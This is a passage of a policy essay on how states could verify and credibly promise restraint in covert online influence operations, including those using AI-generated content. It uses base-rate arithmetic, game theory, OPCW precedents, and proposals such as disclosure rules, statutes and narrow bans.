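State operations are probably rare among suspicious activity online, so accusations are riskier than a test's accuracy suggests. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 suspicious networks of accounts, of which states run 1% and spammers, scammers and fans run the rest. A test that flags 90% of the state-run networks and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 state-run networks and 495 others. Only about 15% of the flagged networks would be state-run.

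| | State-run | Not state-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test catches nine in ten state-run networks, but only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. A government that accused a state after every alarm would be wrong more than five times in six.

The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever investigators search for something rare. Catching more state-run networks hardly helps, since even if the test flagged all 100, only 17% of its alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other networks instead of 5%, about 65% of its alarms would be right.

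Investigators can also apply a second test to the 585 flagged networks. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, 81 state-run networks and about 25 others remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. A third such test raises this to 98%, but the three tests together miss 27 of the 100 state-run networks. The gain in accuracy is the best argument for combining platform data, AI company logs and intelligence.

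The calculation fails if the tests share a weakness. Two tests that look for Russian speakers who post during Moscow office hours would both flag a criminal gang in Moscow, or someone imitating these habits to frame Russia.

A platform does little harm if it removes a spammer's accounts in the mistaken belief that a government owned them, because its rules forbid fake networks whoever runs them. A false accusation against a government is more harmful because it gives the government a genuine grievance and makes its next denial more believable.

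False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors may miss violations but never raise false alarms, so a state that complies need not fear being accused. With influence operations, a state could give up its fake accounts and still be blamed for a criminal gang's. The incentive to comply therefore depends on how much more likely a violator is to be accused than a compliant state. If the chances are 30% and 25%, a state gains little by complying.

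### Proposals for an observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions that would agree on common standards of evidence and share warnings. An impartial international body would weigh the claims in serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify sanctions. The observatory would not impose penalties itself.

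The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the obvious model for an observatory, but its mandate comes from a treaty with an agreed definition of a chemical weapon. An observatory would have no such treaty, and governments do not agree on what an influence operation is. Russia, for example, would want it to investigate foreign broadcasters. A workable mandate would cover only conduct that Russia and other governments both condemn, such as networks of fake personas that post about another country's politics.

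The observatory would also need permission to name culprits. The OPCW got that power for Syria only after a contested vote, and still lacks it for Ukraine. Schroeder and colleagues do not settle who would grant the observatory this power. They describe a network made up largely of private groups, but also call on governments to launch it. Universities could start now without anyone's consent, but the findings would have official standing only if governments created the observatory, which they might never do.

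Access to evidence would be harder to arrange than the mandate. OPCW inspectors enter declared plants and take samples, which separate laboratories test. An observatory would get most of its evidence from companies, and some, such as Telegram, have been reluctant even to moderate content. Colley adds that platform data are hard to verify once a platform has removed the accounts. Platforms could solve this problem by giving the observatory a sealed copy of the data before deleting anything, so that two teams in different countries could analyse it separately. This would be the nearest equivalent to the OPCW's laboratories, but it would not help with open-weight models or give investigators access to government ministries.

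OPCW members fund it through compulsory contributions, so no single critic can close it by cancelling a grant. The collapse of American funding shows the risk to researchers of relying on one government. Technology companies could pay more easily, but they would be funding the body that judged their performance. Small contributions from many governments and foundations would be safer, though they would probably not add up to much.

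Russia would dismiss an unfavourable report, as it dismisses the OPCW's, so the more important audience is governments that have not taken sides. They would look at whom the observatory had been willing to accuse. Taiwan shows the danger of a one-sided record. Its government acts against Chinese operations, but according to Colley the main opposition party calls this hypocritical, because it regards American support for Taiwan as foreign interference too. The observatory would have to name American operations as well, as Meta did in 2022, or it would look like a replacement for the Global Engagement Center.

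### Whether exposure helps the propagandist

Critics argue that publicizing a failed campaign can give it the audience it lacked. Colley thinks that Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated Western news sites, and Spamouflage, a huge Chinese network, received far more attention from journalists and politicians than their results deserved. Schroeder and colleagues write that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt everything they read. Exposure can also help operators impress their superiors, since Dark Clark's operators could now cite OpenAI's high rating in their reports.

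Investigators who publish every mistake they find may also teach operators what to fix. After years of takedowns, the people behind Doppelganger split part of their work into smaller campaigns against Armenia, Moldova and the United States, each with its own methods.

Defenders of public exposure reply that operators need time and money to adapt, and that some operations do not recover. In September 2024 American prosecutors alleged that the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly paid Tenet Media, a company that made political videos for Americans, about $10 million. The company shut down, and YouTube removed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. Larger state campaigns have proved harder to stop. Colley finds that takedowns slow campaigns more often than they end them, and finds little evidence of lasting deterrence.

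Publicizing violations serves a norm better than keeping them secret, because other governments cannot react to a breach they have not heard about. Publicity may still persuade some of them that everybody cheats, as Carnegie and Carson warn. It can also amplify the operation, but investigators can reduce this by reporting how few people the operation reached and by ignoring trivial cases.

It is harder to publish evidence without teaching operators how to improve, because the technical details that would convince a sceptical government would also help operators. The OPCW dealt with a similar conflict after the Salisbury poisoning by publishing a summary and giving its members the full findings. An observatory could do the same with experts from several countries, although a government that runs its own operations would also learn from the confidential version.

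Exposure also achieves little if nobody follows it up. The EU and Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind Doppelganger, but in 2026 the research group EU DisinfoLab reported that the firm could still use hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland.

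## How a sponsor could make its promise believable

Outsiders miss many influence operations and can seldom prove who ordered the ones they find. Other governments therefore can't rely on inspection to check a sponsor's promise of restraint, so the sponsor has to give them another reason to believe it. Scholars of war have studied the similar problem of how a government that wants peace can convince its rivals that it won't attack them later.

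### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make without giving up or risking anything. A government that intends to cheat can make it as easily as an honest one, so listeners learn little from it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. Public pledges against disinformation campaigns are slightly riskier to make, because critics can quote them later.

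A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too damaging for a state that intends to cheat. An honest state need not lose anything by sending one, as the political scientist Brandon Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026). Suppose a government passes a law under which courts can imprison its own officers for running fake accounts abroad. The law does the government no harm if it has no such accounts, but exposes its staff to prison if it plans to keep them.

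Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will incur only if they break their word, typically because voters would punish them. They sink costs when they incur them immediately, whatever they do afterwards, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties leaders' hands, because it costs money and improves their chance of winning. Once his model allowed for this, some leaders did bluff, so even an expensive act does not prove sincerity.

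Yoder thinks that promises of restraint are harder to make believable than threats. Voters who value toughness may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to a rival, and some experiments have found that they punish this less than backing down from a threat, or not at all. Restraint can also leave an honest state exposed to a third country. A rising state also has a reason to behave well for now and cheat later. According to Patell and Guest, however, a survey experiment in Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) found that the prospect of damage to a state's reputation can make such promises credible.

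*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a survey experiment about a dispute between the United States and China, supports the view that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. Powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint, and the United States damaged its own in influence operations with its campaign against Chinese vaccines.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary sacrifices could reassure anyone in the case that worries them most, where a state expects AI to give it lasting dominance. Such a state would sacrifice almost anything to hide its intentions until it had that dominance. A state has much less to gain from covert propaganda, so an ordinary penalty might deter it, provided that somebody notices the violation.

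### A repeated game

A simple game can show how much depends on detection. In each period, two states decide whether to restrain themselves or run covert operations against each other. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state violates |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| This state violates | 5 | 1 |

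If the states played only once, each would violate, because violating gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Both would then receive 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Repetition can change this because a state that violates now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose the other side detects a violation with probability q, and after one detection both states violate from then on.

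Let δ be the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.8, a benefit next period counts for 80% as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit two periods away counts for 64%. A state that cheats once gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. If the other side catches it, it receives 1 instead of 3 in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays only if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

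2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ)

Dividing both sides by 2 and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 − δ ≤ qδ, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat in every period until somebody catches it. If detection is certain, a government needs to give the next period a weight of at least 0.5 to keep its promise. The minimum rises to 0.8 if the probability of detection, q, is 0.25, and to about 0.91 if q is 0.1. A government with a weight of 0.9 would therefore keep its promise if rivals caught one violation in four but break it if they caught one in ten.

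How much a sponsor values future cooperation depends on more than patience. A leader who expects to lose office at the next election has little reason to care about cooperation after it, and an intelligence service that expects its rivals to cheat soon anyway has little cooperation to lose.

### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the punishment is harsher than most real punishments. The United States, for example, renewed its trade agreement with Moscow less than a year after protesting about the Comintern congress. If governments forgive violations, a sponsor loses less by cheating and must value the future even more to keep its promise.

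The game has only two players. A third state, or a private firm with ten thousand accounts, could keep filling the same networks with propaganda, so the payoff from mutual restraint would be less than 3. But third parties can also help by penalising a violator, which makes cheating less attractive.

Domestic law can do the same. At a weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of detection, cheating gains 2 and loses 1.8 on average, a small net gain. If exposure also brought the leader a penalty worth 2, such as a criminal investigation, the expected loss would rise to 2 and the net gain would disappear. Money spent at the start would not change this calculation, because an honest government and a cheating one would both have spent it.

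False accusations have a larger effect. Suppose that rivals accuse a violator with probability q but also wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, and that either accusation ends cooperation. Cheating now raises the risk of a breakdown only from f to q, and the cooperation at stake is worth less because it may collapse anyway. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f)

If q, the chance of a correct accusation, is 0.25, a 5% chance of a false accusation raises the threshold at which restraint is worthwhile from 0.8 to about 0.87. If q is 0.1, the same 5% means restraint is not worthwhile for any government that prefers a benefit today to the same benefit later. This is true whenever a false accusation is at least half as likely as a correct one.

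Some states restrain themselves for reasons the payoffs leave out. Their officials may dislike deceiving foreigners, as several American diplomats did in 2020, or may fear a scandal more than they value the propaganda. If such a government valued violating alone at only 2, it would prefer mutual restraint. Even in a single round, its best choice would be restraint if it thought the other side was at least 50% likely to restrain itself too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A sponsor with these preferences only has to convince others that it has them, while one tempted to cheat must also change its own incentives.

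### A law that binds the sponsor's own services

A government could bind itself with a statute forbidding its services to run covert influence operations abroad. A leader who wanted to cheat would then have to get the statute repealed in public or order subordinates to break the law. Courts, legislators and the subordinates could check compliance. In the United States, Congress would have to repeal the authority for clandestine influence operations that it gave the military in 2019.

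An executive order would be a weaker promise than a statute because any president could revoke it. Patell and Guest call this problem a "type shift", in which a state's intentions change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds. The United States launched a coalition against covert propaganda and ended it 20 months later. Congress can also repeal a statute, but that takes longer and gives other governments warning.

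How much a government risks by breaking its own law also depends on its courts. Russia or China could pass the same law and break it with little risk, because few people would expect their judges to convict an intelligence officer for following orders. American officials would therefore learn less from a Russian statute than Russian officials would learn from an American one.

Staff who know about a violation may be the best inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a check that suits many kinds of agreement. Reuters relied on insiders to uncover the vaccine campaign. If protecting whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, the weight that restraint requires in the game would fall from 0.91 to 0.8.

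A treaty would make repeal harder still, and European governments may soon negotiate one. In May 2026 ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, told its Secretary General to prepare proposals for a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference. According to Kanstinger's *Committee of Ministers Give Green Light to CoE Action on Information Manipulation*, the result could be a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to later agreements or national law. The Council of Europe's secretariat prefers this form, and its director general for human rights said any criminal provisions would be a last resort and optional for members.

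Kanstinger describes the convention's target as covert or deceptive activity by foreign actors. Every government's service is a foreign actor to the public it targets abroad, so the convention could cover members' own operations. But the drafters would have to add a duty to refrain from such operations to the usual duties to detect and resist them. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022.

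### Notice, disclosure and audit

American law already requires presidents to report covert action, which it defines as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. They must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. Patell and Guest describe ways around this. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can tell only a small group of senior members, known as the Gang of Eight. A president can also skip advance notice and report later "in a timely fashion", for which the law sets no deadline, and can extend the secrecy after 180 days. To make a surprise attack harder to hide, Patell and Guest suggest setting a deadline, abolishing the extension and informing more committees. These changes would also apply to covert propaganda.

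A stricter notice rule might still miss military campaigns. John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer, writes for the Modern War Institute that federal law classes clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. He thinks this probably exempts deepfakes that support military campaigns from the law on covert action. The military ran the vaccine campaign, so the rule would have to name military influence operations. Congress already requires the intelligence agencies to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections, and it could require the same notice when American agencies aim fakes at a foreign public.

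Notifying the legislature makes it riskier for a sponsor to break its promise, because opposition legislators may object, cut the funding or leak. But foreign governments cannot attend classified briefings, so notification reassures them only if they trust the legislature.

Disclosing past operations would give outsiders more to examine. The sponsor would lose some of its methods and embarrass itself, but it would suffer most of that harm whether or not it cheated later, and it could admit to defunct networks while running new ones. Russia's military institutes stayed closed to outsiders after Boris Yeltsin's 1992 admission about biological weapons. A confession about fake accounts would be easier to test, because Meta and other platforms could check the sponsor's list for omissions against the networks they had already removed.

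Regular audits would place a continuing burden on a sponsor after it made its promise. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI and classed sustained verification as an "installment cost" of this kind. Foreign auditors would expose spies, so the auditors would have to be domestic officials with security clearances. An agency could help them by using only AI systems that keep readable records. It could still run a secret campaign with an open-weight model on a separate computer, but it would have to evade its own procurement rules.

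Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which a state deposits money or other assets with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. They doubt that any politically acceptable deposit could outweigh the gains from world dominance. A deposit against propaganda would be more manageable. A 2024 US contract for clandestine influence services was worth $493 million. If a campaign were worth that much to the United States and had a 10% chance of being detected, the deposit would have to be about $5 billion. The larger difficulty is finding a judge whom both sides would allow to seize it.

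### A promise not to go first

For the think-tank report *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) presented five hypothetical crises to six current or former leaders in defence, intelligence, technology and policy. A technology executive favoured a "no-first-use policy" that would still let a government answer a deepfake with many of its own. A retired general from outside the United States also thought retaliation in kind might be acceptable.

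The Geneva Protocol was in effect a similar promise about gas. It held fairly well between the main powers in the Second World War because an army would usually know who had gassed it. With fake accounts, each government can believe or pretend that the other went first. The Pentagon and Yevgeny Prigozhin both claimed to be answering the other side's propaganda. A sponsor that planned to cheat would therefore lose very little by making this promise.

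One military leader in the interviews said that if a Silicon Valley company released a deepfake of Xi Jinping, China would mistakenly blame the United States. A sponsor could reduce the danger of such a mistake by promising to reply only after it had published its evidence, and only under its own name. In a later article, *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) suggest that democracies answer a dictatorship's fakes with clearly labelled ones that teach the public how easy they are to make. This reply would not break the norm, because a labelled video deceives nobody.

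### A narrower ban

A sponsor could make its promise easier to keep by promising less. Judging by the game, a good place to start is conduct that gains a cheat little but does much damage when everybody engages in it. Interference in public health fits this well. The Center for Global Development's *It’s Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* proposes amending Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that restricts assassination, to bar American intelligence and psychological operations from involving or interfering with health programmes.

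The idea has a precedent. The CIA used a vaccination drive as cover while looking for Osama bin Laden, and distrust of vaccines in South Asia rose after the story leaked. In December 2012 gunmen shot ten polio vaccination workers in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The CIA later stopped using vaccination drives as cover, but its rule covered only one agency and one technique, so it did not stop the Pentagon from disparaging Chinese vaccines in 2020.

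Impersonating real people is easier to define. Tramazzo separates deepfakes of living people who have not consented from those of consenting people, the dead, and people who never existed. Under a ban on the unconsented kind, the person in the video could say at once that it was false, even if proving who made it took longer. But the ban would not cover invented citizens, and most of the operations that investigators have documented depend on them.

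Elections are the hardest of these subjects because a state that helps a friendly candidate win may benefit for years, even though platforms and researchers watch elections closely and are more likely to detect interference. A promise to leave elections alone would reassure other governments more than a promise about vaccines, and a government that planned to cheat would lose more by letting its own courts enforce the promise.

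A ban on one kind of influence operation also reveals little about whether the sponsor would give up others. Yoder notes that observers often cannot tell which issue motivates a cooperative act, so if Washington banned health propaganda, Beijing might conclude only that Washington no longer finds it useful. President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 could be read the same way, as a sign that the United States no longer found those weapons useful.

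A government that makes a promise about influence operations needs a test that others can apply. A list of forbidden acts provides one without settling which foreign influence is acceptable in general. The philosopher Beba Cibralic (2023), in *Influence, War, and Ethics*, doubts that any simple line can settle that question, and does not want the debate to centre on features such as a hidden speaker. This is a reasonable objection to a complete theory of propaganda, but the list is not meant to be one.

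Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation* proposes an international agreement on disclosing synthetic media. An honest state would lose little by labelling its videos, but a covert operator would leave the label off because it would expose the deception. Posts that a person wrote under an invented identity would not need a label.

### Whether democracies should renounce these tools

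The broadest proposal is in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), a collaboration between OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown. The report suggests that a coalition of states could agree not to use language models for propaganda, punish members that broke the agreement and reward states that joined. It also suggests that marketing firms could refuse to sell such campaigns to politicians. The report presents the coalition as a possibility and does not endorse it.

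Penalties and rewards from a coalition would make cheating less attractive than it is in a game between two states. But the proposed ban depends on whether a person or a model wrote a post, and a rival often cannot tell. A promise not to invent fake citizens, whether a person or a model writes their posts, would cover more operations and be easier to investigate.

Byman and colleagues recommend a presumption against government use of deepfakes, because a government caught lying may not be believed later, but they would allow rare exceptions, such as preventing a genocide. For the United States, they propose a White House commission with members from the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments, the intelligence director's office and civil society. The commission would weigh each proposal's likely effect, audience, harm and legality, and the president would have to approve any use.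 An earlier Brookings report, from January 2023, had proposed a similar review and a code of conduct for governments' use of deepfakes.

The commission would have given the State Department the kind of say it lost under Defense Secretary Mark Esper's 2019 order. It probably would not have stopped the vaccine campaign, though, since that campaign relied on false names and ordinary text. It would also do little to reassure foreigners, because they would have to trust the judgment of a secret panel that approves some deceptions. Byman and colleagues do want the government to publish the procedure, which would at least let critics ask whether officials had followed it.

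Tramazzo would allow deepfakes in armed conflict, much as armies have long used decoys, but not in situations short of armed conflict. In one of his examples, a leader agrees in advance that his government may keep broadcasting his image after his death, to hide the loss from the enemy.

Supporters of covert campaigns answer that such restraint disarms only one side. William Marcellino of RAND made a version of this argument about AI. In the game, a state whose rival violates the norm receives 0 if it restrains itself and 1 if it violates too. The argument is strong if covert propaganda works and nothing else can replace it.

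The American record gives little support to either assumption. Few real users responded to the Pentagon accounts that Twitter and Meta removed, and Washington had options that didn't require fake personas. A former White House lawyer told Byman and colleagues that the United States should expose Russian deepfakes early and use cyber tools to stop their spread. A democracy's deceptions can also do harm at home, where Byman and colleagues fear that a leaked fake could weaken trust in official advice on vaccines.

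Tramazzo's exception for armed conflict is reasonable because the case for covert methods is stronger in war, when a false order might save a city. But the exception would need a definition of armed conflict that officials could not stretch. Esper's order blurred the line between armed conflict and peace, and under it American soldiers deceived civilians in the Philippines, an ally at peace with the United States.
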